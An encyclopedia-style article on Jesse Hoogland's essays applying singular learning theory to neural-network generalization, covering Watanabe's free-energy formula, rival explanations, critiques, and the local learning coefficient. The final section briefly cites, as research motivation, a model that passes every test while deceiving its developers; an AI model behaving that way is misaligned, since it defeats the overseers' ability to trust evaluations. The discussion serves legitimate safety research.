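# Jesse Hoogland's essays on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

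## The author, the site, and the question of why neural networks generalize

Jesse Hoogland researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. His essays apply singular learning theory (SLT) to neural networks. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where different parameters can give the same function. Hoogland argues that the geometry of a network's error explains why the network does well on data it has never seen, and that researchers can tell when new abilities form by tracking this geometry during training.

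Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and co-founded a health-technology startup before he turned to AI safety, according to *Announcing Timaeus*. He entered the field through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* lists him in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, in the winter 2022–23 cohort. His first essays on SLT date from January 2023. He then helped organize a conference in Berkeley on SLT and another in Oxford on developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. In October 2023 he and his colleagues announced Timaeus, a research organization for both subjects, with Hoogland as executive director. In 2026, as Hoogland and his co-founders announced on LessWrong, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute started Resolution,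 a nonprofit for alignment research.

LessWrong is a discussion forum where much alignment research first appears. Hoogland's January 2023 essay on singularities and generalization is posted there as a link to his personal site. Most of his later essays are LessWrong posts, some of them joint. He has also posted there on other subjects, including a technical primer on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024.

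### Parameters, loss and generalization

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in those steps. A straight line $y = ax + b$ has two parameters, while even a modest image classifier has more than a million.

Training needs $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. If $w$ stands for all the parameters together and $f_w$ for the function they produce, the training loss is the average

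$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i).$$

Learning theorists call the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk. If each setting of the parameters is a place on a map and the loss there is its height, the resulting surface of hills and valleys is the loss landscape. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction is downhill for that batch, and moves the parameters a short step that way.

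A low training loss is not enough, since a lookup table of the training examples also has one. The aim is generalization, good performance on new data from the same source. Theorists write $R(w)$ for the population risk, the average loss over everything the source could produce, and study the generalization gap $R(w) - R_n(w)$. This gap doesn't measure performance on data from a different source. When a commenter on one of Hoogland's posts objected that language models fail at recursive problems and so generalize less than people think, another replied that this was a different failing from the one Hoogland was discussing.

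Bayesian learning does not pick a single $w$. It starts from a prior, a probability $\varphi(w)$ for each parameter setting before any data arrive, and updates it to the posterior,

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nR_n(w)},$$

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Lower loss brings exponentially more weight, but a large region of decent settings can still outweigh one excellent setting. SLT is a theory of this posterior. SGD, by contrast, ends at one point, and that difference returns in nearly every dispute over what Hoogland's essays establish.

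### Networks that memorize noise

The classical explanation of generalization was roughly that a class of models too limited to fit noise will not fit the training data by accident. For example, a straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so if a line does pass through a hundred points, the pattern is probably real. Theorists turned this into upper bounds on the gap between training and test error. These bounds are larger for more flexible classes and shrink as the number of examples grows.

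Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether neural networks are limited in this way. (Hoogland's post on generalization dates the paper to 2018.) They gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing the settings. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on its random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor, and the networks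 could also fit images made of random pixels.

The same paper shows that such networks can memorize. It gives a short construction of a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters that can reproduce any labeling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters would be enough, and the Inception network had sixteen times as many. The surprising result was how easily SGD found parameters that memorized the labels.

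Rademacher complexity, one of the standard measures of flexibility, is the average success of the best model in a class at matching random $\pm 1$ labels. A class that matches them perfectly scores 1, the maximum, and a bound based on it then permits any error at all. Any bound that depends only on the images and the class of functions has a similar problem. The two Inception runs used the same images and the same class, so such a bound must cover both runs. It therefore has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points even for the run where the observed gap was 14.

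Regularization, the use of penalties or other devices that push training toward simpler solutions, does not seem to explain why these networks generalize. When Zhang and colleagues removed both data augmentation and weight decay, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of random labels with its regularizers on. The one exception was an AlexNet that failed to converge on random labels under weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that deep networks have no simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalize on natural data.

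### The "Shallow Reality" sequence

Hoogland's fullest treatment of why neural networks generalize is *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of LessWrong posts from 2023. He had worried that he was too attached to SLT and went looking for useful theory elsewhere. In the opening post, he reported finding little and said he hoped readers would correct him.

The series follows a division familiar from Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. Let $f$ be the trained model and $f^*$ the best model in its class. Then

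$$R(f) = [R(f) - R_n(f)] + [R_n(f) - R_n(f^*)] + [R_n(f^*) - R(f^*)] + R(f^*).$$

The identity is trivial because the terms cancel in pairs, but each piece corresponds to a problem. $R(f^*)$ is the approximation error, the lowest error any model in the class can achieve. $R_n(f) - R_n(f^*)$ is the optimization error, the gap on the training data between the trained model and that best model. The other two bracketed terms concern the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it was drawn from. Hoogland promised a post on each problem, but the one on optimization does not appear in his list of LessWrong posts up to February 2025.

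He began with empirical risk minimization, the framework in which a learner searches a class of functions for the one with the lowest training loss. He complained that it hides the underlying probabilities. Minimizing squared error, for instance, is the same as maximizing the probability of the data under the assumption that each answer is a true value plus Gaussian noise, but a theorist who starts from the loss never has to state that assumption. He also thought that risk discards too much information. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers have the same risk if each is right half the time. He proposed borrowing from statistical physics and describing models by several measurable quantities, with risk as only one of them.

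The example is sound, but the criticism of the framework did not hold up well. A commenter who had published on empirical risk minimization replied that it solves the well-defined problem of finding, with high probability, a predictor close to the best one available. Someone who only wants predictions doesn't need to model the whole distribution of the data. Hoogland later agreed, called his post outdated and too provocative, and said that his post on generalization had held up much better. Little in the rest of the series depends on the criticized post.

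*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that the known approximation theorems are either too general or too contrived. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. Polynomials can do this too, as Weierstrass proved in 1885, and the theorems leave open how large the network must be. It may need to be enormous, since an arbitrary yes-or-no function of $d$ binary inputs takes $2^d$ bits to write down, and even a small black-and-white image has hundreds of pixels. The contrived results are "depth separations", proofs that deep networks can represent some particular function with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. Most of these functions, such as sawtooth waves, are artificial, and SGD fails in practice to learn some that a deep network could express. Still, many have parts that must be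 computed in sequence, and the post takes this as a hint about real data. Adding a long list of numbers, for example, is easy for anyone who can add two and repeat. Explaining why networks approximate well would then also require explaining which functions occur in the real world.

The November 2023 post on generalization contains the main argument. Hoogland sorts the complexity measures in the literature by whether they apply to a whole class of models, a single model, or a subclass in between.

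The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points, if they are not all on one line, under all eight ways of assigning two labels. No set of four points allows this. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Lines therefore have VC dimension 3. A bound based on the VC dimension is useful only when there are many more training examples than the VC dimension. A network that can fit any labeling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound is not useful for it, which is the failure that Zhang and colleagues exposed.

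A popular way to predict how well a single model generalizes is to measure how flat the loss is around the parameters where training ended. The idea is that if small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss, new data should barely alter it either. But flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function. Consider a two-parameter network $f(x) = abx$, where the right answer is $x$ and the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, so they generalize equally well. Yet the total curvature of the loss at a minimum is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$. Researchers have devised versions of flatness that avoid this defect, but Hoogland cites tests on transformers in which those also correlated poorly, or even negatively, with generalization. His deeper objection is that the usual curvature analysis assumes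 a bowl with a single lowest point, whereas the lowest points in this example form a curve, $ab = 1$.

His own proposal is to measure subclasses, that is, regions of parameter space. SLT assigns each region a free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the region gives the data. For large $n$ it is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in the region and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient, the theory's number for effective complexity. The posterior concentrates where $F$ is lowest. Suppose region A reaches a loss of 0.11 with $\lambda = 10$, and region B a loss of 0.10 with $\lambda = 30$. At 1,000 examples the free energies are about 179 for A and 307 for B, so nearly all the probability lies in A, the simpler region. At 100,000 examples they are about 11,115 and 10,345, and B has taken over. The balance tips near 20,000. Nobody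 has to add a penalty for complexity, because Bayesian learning makes the trade automatically, and for an idealized Bayesian learner SLT yields the actual size of the generalization error in the large-data limit rather than a ceiling on it.

Hoogland acknowledged that the formula shows a learner will prefer a simple region with low loss if there is one, but not why natural data should provide one. He thought explaining this would require knowing what is special about such data and about the architectures. A commenter pointed out another gap, between Bayesian results and training with SGD.

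### Replies and rival explanations

The sharpest reply to the series was a comment on its opening post. The commenter agreed that learning theory left much to be desired, but said any replacement should predict non-trivial properties of real networks. By that standard, the commenter wrote, SLT had so far done less than the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks that Hoogland had advised readers to get over. The commenter added that several other research programs looked at least as promising as SLT. Another commenter urged Hoogland to write a paper for a venue where mathematicians could check it, since LessWrong readers could not.

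Hoogland answered that he planned a more technical and more diplomatic version, and he granted that interesting work was being done outside the classical approach. He gave his clearest answer about prediction in a mid-2023 interview, where he said the theory's most interesting prediction was that training should show phase transitions, sudden changes in the computation a network performs. He cautioned that the theory concerned Bayesian learning and that its extension to SGD still needed work. This was a weak answer in 2023, because a forecast of sudden changes is hard to disprove when it doesn't specify which changes will happen or when.

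Wilson (2025) raises a different challenge in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a position paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. He argues that older theory already explains everything Zhang and colleagues found. His explanation relies on a "soft inductive bias", which means allowing every solution but favoring the simple ones. He shows the supposedly strange behavior of neural networks in a model from introductory statistics, a polynomial of order 150 fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial stays simple when the data are simple, but it fits pure noise perfectly.

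The formal part of Wilson's case rests on PAC-Bayes bounds and a close relative, the countable hypothesis bound. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the weight the theorist gives hypothesis $h$ before seeing the data. If short descriptions get high weight, the penalty depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, however flexible its class is. This avoids the random-label problem, as CIFAR-10 illustrates. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which pushes the penalty above 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, which is correct because random labels leave nothing to generalize. A network that fitted the true labels and compressed to 1,400 bits would have a penalty of about 0.10 at 95% confidence.

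Compression to 175 bytes is severe, which helps explain why tight bounds are hard to get. The best result Wilson cites for this dataset, by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022, guarantees an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland had discussed the same paper's bounds in his post on generalization and judged them far from constraining real systems. He noted that even on handwritten digits, the best guarantees were about ten times the actual error of good networks.

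Wilson and Hoogland are asking for different things. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had found a formal measure under which such large networks are simple. Compressed size is such a measure, so Wilson is right on that point, and Hoogland dismissed the older theory too broadly. But a ceiling of 16.6% does not explain why a network lands well below it, or which of the many solutions training selects. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better.

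Wilson's and Hoogland's pieces are also more alike than their titles suggest. Wilson ties PAC-Bayes bounds to the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data under the prior, whose negative logarithm is SLT's free energy. He argues that large networks succeed because flat, compressible solutions take up far more of parameter space than overfitted ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and got generalization competitive with SGD's. This gives some support to Hoogland's use of a Bayesian theory for networks that aren't trained in a Bayesian way.

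The argument revived in April 2026, when *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) made the case that such a theory is emerging and called it "learning mechanics". According to the LessWrong review *Quick Paper Review*, the theory aims to predict coarse statistics of training accurately in the average case. The reviewer was skeptical and followed up with a post on Zhang and colleagues, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) dates to 25 April, and a day later with *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*.

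This second post concerns a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter. After 2016, many theorists had switched to bounds on the gap between training and test error that depend on the trained network, for example through the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that, with more data, the test error fell while these bounds rose. They also built a case in which the whole method must fail. In it, a linear classifier is trained on inputs with a few coordinates of signal and many of noise. Training aligns the weights with the signal but also stores the noise of the training examples. The stored noise does no harm on new inputs, because their noise is almost perpendicular to it. But if the noise in every training example is reversed, the classifier gets all of them wrong, even though the reversed set is as typical a sample as the original. A bound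 that has to hold for every classifier on every typical sample must allow for this failure, so it is useless for a classifier that generalizes well.

Hoogland had called uniform bounds of this kind the wrong approach, and the construction supports his view. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness, so the construction also counts somewhat against Wilson's position. It shows that a network can generalize even when bounds of this family cannot prove that it does, but it does not invalidate a guarantee that Lotfi and colleagues computed for a real network.

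A few days later the same writer published a partial retraction, after conversations and further reading led them to mean-field theory and Greg Yang's Tensor Programs. This work describes very wide networks that still learn features, and it had produced a practical recipe for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones. The writer used to suggest that mathematically minded newcomers perhaps try SLT, but would now recommend this work first. The writer still thought the question of why SGD on very large networks generalizes was far from settled. When a reader asked whether SLT had already answered it, a commenter sympathetic to the theory said no, because SLT shows that good generalization is possible in Bayesian learning with very large models, but not why it happens.

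## Singularities as an explanation of generalization

Hoogland made a bolder claim in his first essay on SLT, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (January 2023), than in his later series. He argued that networks with millions of parameters generalize because they behave as if they had far fewer, and that singularities determine this effective number. A singularity is a point, such as a crossing or a cusp, where the set of minimum-loss parameters has no well-defined tangent.

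The argument has five premises: (1) many parameter settings give the same function; (2) as a result, a standard formula for comparing models fails; (3) Watanabe's formula replaces it; (4) the new formula favors regions with a small learning coefficient; and (5) networks can enter such regions through symmetries that depend on their weights. The first four are mathematics about Bayesian learning, and later critics accepted them. The disagreements begin when the argument moves from Bayesian learning to trained networks.

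### From the Bayesian Information Criterion to Watanabe's formula

A network with a single hidden neuron illustrates the first premise. Let $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. Flipping the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves the function unchanged, and if $a = 0$ the output is zero whatever $b$ is. MPI-CBG's *Conference on singular learning theory*, a report on a 2026 workshop at a Max Planck institute in Dresden, notes that this redundancy makes a model singular.

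Bayesian statisticians compare models by their free energy, but an exact calculation requires an average over every parameter setting. The usual shortcut treats the posterior as a Gaussian bell curve around the best setting. With $n$ examples the bell is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ wide in each direction, so with $d$ parameters the well-fitting region has a volume of about $n^{-d/2}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is the complexity term in the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC),

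$$F \approx nL + \frac{d}{2}\log n.$$

However, if moving in some direction leaves the function unchanged, the region does not shrink in that direction as data accumulate. The posterior is then not a bell curve, and the BIC penalizes the model for a parameter that has no effect on the function. The essay also criticizes the common fix of adding a small number to every measured curvature so that none is zero. This hides the flat directions, which lower the effective number of parameters.

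Watanabe's formula, which appeared earlier without its last term, holds for singular models too:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

As before, $F$ is the free energy, $n$ the number of examples and $L$ the lowest loss. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$, and the multiplicity $m$, a whole number of at least 1, makes a smaller correction. Logarithms are natural. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives the full version, which has a further random term that does not grow with $n$. In a regular model, which has no such redundancy, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and the formula becomes the BIC.

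Both numbers describe how much room there is near the minimum. As Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, states the relation, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

for small $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the demand for accuracy tightens.

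Three loss landscapes, each with two parameters, show the difference from the BIC. Let $K(w)$ be the loss at $w$ minus the minimum loss, and let $n = 10{,}000$, so $\log n \approx 9.21$.

| Excess loss $K$ | Lowest points | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Complexity cost in SLT | Complexity cost in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | a single point | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| $w_1^2$ | a line | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
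| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

These landscapes are simple enough that we can check the formula by direct integration. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, the exact penalties are about 9.5, 4.7 and 3.0. The formula is off by a constant, as expected, but it ranks the landscapes correctly. At equal loss, the model with crossing lines assigns the data about 630 times the probability that the bowl does.

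Most of the reduction comes from having a flat line, since the crossing changes only $m$. Other singularities lower $\lambda$ itself. For $K = (w_1^2 - w_2^3)^2$, whose lowest points form a curve with a cusp, $\lambda$ is 1/2 on the smooth parts and 5/12 at the cusp. Hoogland opens the essay by dismissing the idea that broad, flat basins explain generalization, but near the end apologizes for this and says that low curvature is probably a useful proxy.

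*Patterning* (2026) calls the posterior's preference for regions with a small $\lambda$ "internal model selection". A small $\lambda$ also means better predictions. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety* that the expected generalization error of Bayesian learning is $\lambda/n$ for large $n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. At 10,000 examples, the error is 0.0001 for the bowl and 0.00005 for the crossing lines.

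### Resolution of singularities

Computing $\lambda$ is hard near a crossing or a cusp, where the usual tools of calculus break down. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the formal definition through a zeta function,

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z \varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior. The largest value of $z$ at which this function becomes infinite, its largest pole, is $-\lambda$, and $m$ is the order of that pole. If $K$ is a product of powers, the integral splits into easy pieces. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ with the uniform prior it equals $1/(2z+1)^2$, which has a pole of order 2 at $z = -1/2$. Hence $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

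Most loss functions are not products of powers, so Watanabe's proof turns them into such products using Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) explains that resolution replaces the singular points of a set with smooth ones and leaves the rest unchanged, usually by repeating an operation called blowing up. Hoogland compared the original set to the shadow of a smooth object. For instance, a wire loop can cast a shadow that crosses itself even though the wire does not.

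The bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ needs only one blow-up. Substituting $w_1 = u$ and $w_2 = uv$ turns the loss into $u^2(1+v^2)$, and since $1+v^2$ is never zero, only the power of $u$ matters. The change of coordinates also multiplies areas by $|u|$, so the zeta function contains the integral of $|u|^{2z+1}$. This becomes infinite at $z = -1$, which gives $\lambda = 1$. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a finite number of such steps is enough for any analytic function, meaning one that a power series describes around every point.

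In September 2026, Resolution, the nonprofit that Hoogland co-founded, formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Clark (2026) describes the work in *Import AI 478*. A researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan of small steps that followed the existing literature. An orchestrating agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics and write the code. They produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of \$135,000. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), the researcher intervened at about 30 points, and substantial refactoring followed the final audit.

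Formalizing Hironaka's theorem is useful for automation, but it does not make Hoogland's argument more likely to be true, because the theorem was never in doubt. Clark reports that Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of SLT, and that it hopes to understand sampling better and eventually to shape what models learn. EconoTimes notes that Resolution reported no test in which a model became safer.

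### Symmetries that depend on the weights

The fifth premise concerns neural networks. Some of their symmetries are generic, meaning that the architecture guarantees them at every parameter setting. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Every solution has these generic symmetries, so they can't be used to distinguish one solution from another.

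Hoogland was more interested in the symmetries that appear only at particular weights. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can vary without changing the network's output. Several nonzero weights can also cancel each other out. In the single-neuron network $a\tanh(bx)$, if the right answer is always zero, the excess loss near the origin is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is the landscape with two crossing lines. A neuron that the data do not require therefore adds fewer than two effective parameters, even though it has two weights. On this account, a network can reduce its number of effective parameters during training by moving to weights with more symmetry.

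A commenter on a later LessWrong post gave a larger version of the argument. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the learner has four. The learner's best solutions include extra flat directions, because it can switch off the fourth neuron or split another neuron's work between the two. Data from a four-neuron network would leave no such freedom. This ties a small $\lambda$ to simple data, if "simple" means that a small network can produce it.

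But a loss landscape can contain simple solutions that the training method doesn't find. Hoogland wrote that optimizers perform a kind of internal model selection even if they are not doing Bayesian inference. He also wrote that his biggest source of doubt was how optimization relates to Bayesian inference.

### The random walk and its test

A follow-up essay, *Spooky action at a distance in the loss landscape*, offers an intuition for why SGD might end up near singularities. Late in training, the loss has nearly stopped falling, and differences between small batches of data jiggle the parameters along the valley floor. Hoogland pictures a walker on a set of crossing curves. Near a point where several curves cross, more of the available steps lead toward or over the crossing than away from it (six against one in his illustration), so the walker tends to get trapped there.

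He supported this with a walker on polygons that share a corner. In the long run, such a walker visits each node in proportion to the number of its neighbors. If two loops of 10 nodes share one node, the shared node has four neighbors and the other 18 have two each, so the shared node gets 4/40, or 10%, of the visits, and every other node gets 5%. With loops of 1,000 nodes, the shared node gets only 4/4,000, or 0.1%, because there are now 1,998 other nodes, though it still gets twice as many visits as any one of them. Hoogland took infinitely fine loops as the continuous case, and in that limit the shared node's fraction of the visits falls to zero. Motion along the curves therefore cannot explain why a singularity would dominate.

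His second simulation let the walker leave the valley floor, and there the probability did pile up at the crossing, because the volume of low-loss parameters is concentrated there. In the landscape $w_1^2w_2^2$, the band of parameters with loss below $\varepsilon$ extends $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|w_1|$ to either side of the $w_1$ axis, so it widens toward the crossing. If the walker's long-run density is proportional to $e^{-10{,}000K}$ on the square from −1 to 1, the central square from −0.1 to 0.1 has 1% of the area but about 18% of the probability. An even spread along the two lines would give it 10%. The concentration strengthens only slowly as the noise falls, with the share reaching about 55% when the factor in the exponent rises to 100 million.

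This fits a caveat in the essay. Hoogland called the picture hand-waving and credited "Dan" with the proper way to think about it, the density of states, which measures the parameter volume at each level of loss.

Larsson has since given the idea more support. He models SGD as gradient descent with noise of equal strength in every direction and considers very small learning rates. When the loss is lowest along two crossing lines, his heuristic calculation shows that parameters on either line drift, on average, toward the crossing at a rate inversely proportional to their distance from it. In the small-learning-rate limit, they reach the crossing and stay there. For general analytic losses, he derives a candidate for the limiting motion in which the parameters move to increasingly singular parts of the minimum-loss set.

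The result is still not a theorem about SGD. Larsson does not prove that the noisy process converges to his candidate, and real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. He also holds the training set fixed while the learning rate shrinks, whereas Watanabe's formula applies as the number of examples grows.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raises another difficulty. A reader of Hoogland's first essay trained small tanh networks and found directions of zero curvature at the minimum, but these disappeared when the reader added weight decay. The reply was that regularization does tend to break these symmetries, but that the underlying singularities would still matter. Larsson supports this prediction when the penalty is weak relative to the loss, because weight decay then adds a drift along the minimum-loss set without changing the rest of his result.

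*Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as a form of diffusion whose long-run distribution is a Bayesian posterior reweighted by how accessible each region is to the optimizer. A region can therefore have high posterior probability even though SGD rarely reaches it. The model also suggests that regions with a large volume of good parameters slow SGD down and trap it, as Hoogland had guessed.

### The essay's other doubts

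Hoogland conceded two further objections. The first was that his presentation assumes realizability, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is never the case for real data. He expected the theory to extend fairly easily to the unrealizable case for one broad class of models, and regarded the rest as unexplored. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) had already partly addressed the problem by proposing a criterion that agrees with the free energy to leading order even without realizability. Its proof relies on technical conditions that large networks may not satisfy.

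The other objection is that "generalization error" means something different in SLT than it does to engineers. In SLT, it is the error, measured in log probability, of a prediction averaged over the whole posterior. Engineers usually measure how often a single trained network is wrong on a test set. Hoogland called the objection "pretty valid" and hoped to derive the engineers' measure from the SLT one.

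Hoogland thought the objection that ReLU networks are not analytic was unimportant. Joar Skalse, a researcher who had worked on generalization, later gave a reason to take it more seriously. If the loss is $\min(|w_1|, |w_2|)$, the lowest points again form two crossing lines, but the band of low loss has the same width all along them. A random walker is near the crossing more often than near any other single point, but it does not come to spend most of its time there. A smooth approximation of this loss would restore the concentration near the crossing, but only at a scale where the approximation differs from the original.

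### Does the argument need singularities?

*My impression of singular learning theory*, a LessWrong post from 2023, retells the theory without any geometry. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so a network has only finitely many settings. Let $N(f)$ be the number of settings that produce the function $f$. If SGD visits settings in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$ for some constant $\beta$, it arrives at $f$ with probability proportional to

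$$N(f)\,e^{-\beta L(f)}.$$

Functions that many parameter settings produce have an advantage. The post argues that, for a flexible architecture, these will also be the simple functions. If so, the network generalizes.

One commenter objected that nobody could compute $N(f)$, because it depends on the details of the number format. Another raised the function $\theta_1\theta_2x$ with loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, which is zero along the same crossing lines as before. Every point on the lines gives the zero function, so $N(f)$ is the same for all of them, whereas SLT favors the crossing. The post's author replied that a count of nearby settings would also favor the crossing, and conceded that the post had left this out. The second commenter granted that the two accounts then agree qualitatively.

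The author then asked a harder question: if all these points compute the same function, why does it matter for generalization which one SGD finds? The commenter suggested that it matters if training stops early. An error of 0.01 in each parameter near the crossing gives the function $0.0001x$, while the same error near $(0, 1)$ gives about $0.01x$. This benefit is modest, so in this example, at least, the attraction of the singularity does little to explain why the learned function is good.

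### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In November 2023 Skalse made this the center of a longer criticism. SLT shows that a Bayesian learner will favor functions with a small learning coefficient, he wrote, but not that these are the functions people would consider simple or likely. He constructed a learner for which they are not:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

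Given the single data point $(1, 1)$, a person would guess the constant function $f(x) = 1$. In Skalse's example, a learner that satisfies SLT's assumptions favors the more complicated function $x^4$. Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient because it uses one parameter and leaves the others more freedom.

The example needs a correction. With a single data point, $\theta_1$ can compensate for any change in the other parameters, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface with $\lambda = 1/2$ everywhere. If the data cover enough values of $x$ to determine the polynomial, $\lambda$ is 5/2 whether the true function is $x^4$ or the constant 1. But the multiplicity is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant, so the penalty in Watanabe's formula is smaller for $x^4$ by $4\log\log n$. Skalse's point still holds, but the preference for $x^4$ is weaker than he thought.

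He concluded that SLT needs the extra assumption that a small $\lambda$ goes with simplicity in neural networks. He thought this assumption was probably true but made SLT unnecessary. On his own account, the map from parameters to functions gives most of the volume to simple functions, and SGD behaves roughly like random sampling among the functions that fit the data. He therefore did not consider the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning a serious problem. A commenter replied that this explanation was also incomplete, because any simple map from parameters to functions, even one that generalizes badly, is biased against very complex functions, so the bias alone does not explain what is special about neural networks.

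Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Skalse's claim that SLT ignores the map from parameters to functions. The learning coefficient depends on that map, the prior and the true distribution, which is why the unusual polynomial gives a strange result. Foré added that SLT does have a result about generalization in Bayesian learning, the same $\lambda/n$ law, but that deep learning researchers are mostly interested in other quantities.

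The most productive reply came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who later became head of research at Timaeus. He separated the general question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalize from the specific question of why neural networks generalize on natural data. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering the general question, apart from open issues such as the limit of infinite data and the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, which he considered larger than Skalse did. SLT reduces the specific question to why $\lambda$ and a related quantity are low for such networks and data, and Murfet said it had no deep answer to that. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

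Murfet conceded that the title of Hoogland's essay was "clickbaity", but he had no objection to the text, which lists obstacles to its own argument at length. He also accepted that introductions to SLT on LessWrong had led readers to think the specific question was settled, and said he had met people who believed this. Skalse conceded that Watanabe's theorems were true and non-trivial, that his own polynomial was pathological, and that a small $\lambda$ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in real networks.

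Another supporter of SLT tried to turn that correlation into a principle. The supporter argued that the polynomial has the same symmetries at every parameter setting, while a neural network gains symmetries where its function is simple. For example, if a ReLU network's graph is made of straight segments and two neighboring segments line up, the point where they meet can move without changing the function. Skalse answered that this was probably true of neural networks but depended on how they represent functions. The supporter agreed, and hoped that the symmetries would contain everything relevant about the representation.

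Murfet no longer thought SLT's main value was in explaining generalization. He expected it to be more useful for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training, and Skalse had said much the same in his criticism.

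## The local learning coefficient as a measure of a network's complexity

Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a model as a whole, but training produces one particular setting of the weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same quantity for the neighborhood of that setting. Hoogland and his Timaeus colleague Stan van Wingerden argued for it in an October 2023 LessWrong essay.

Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) begin *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* with the safety problem that two models may give the same answers on every test and still behave differently later, for example because one is deceiving its developers. Comparing the models' weights doesn't help, since very different weights can compute the same function, and comparing their outputs would take an astronomical number of inputs. Hoogland and van Wingerden therefore borrow an idea from mathematics, where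 a single number can show that two spaces differ. On this view, models with different local learning coefficients (LLCs) are qualitatively different, though models with the same LLC may differ too.

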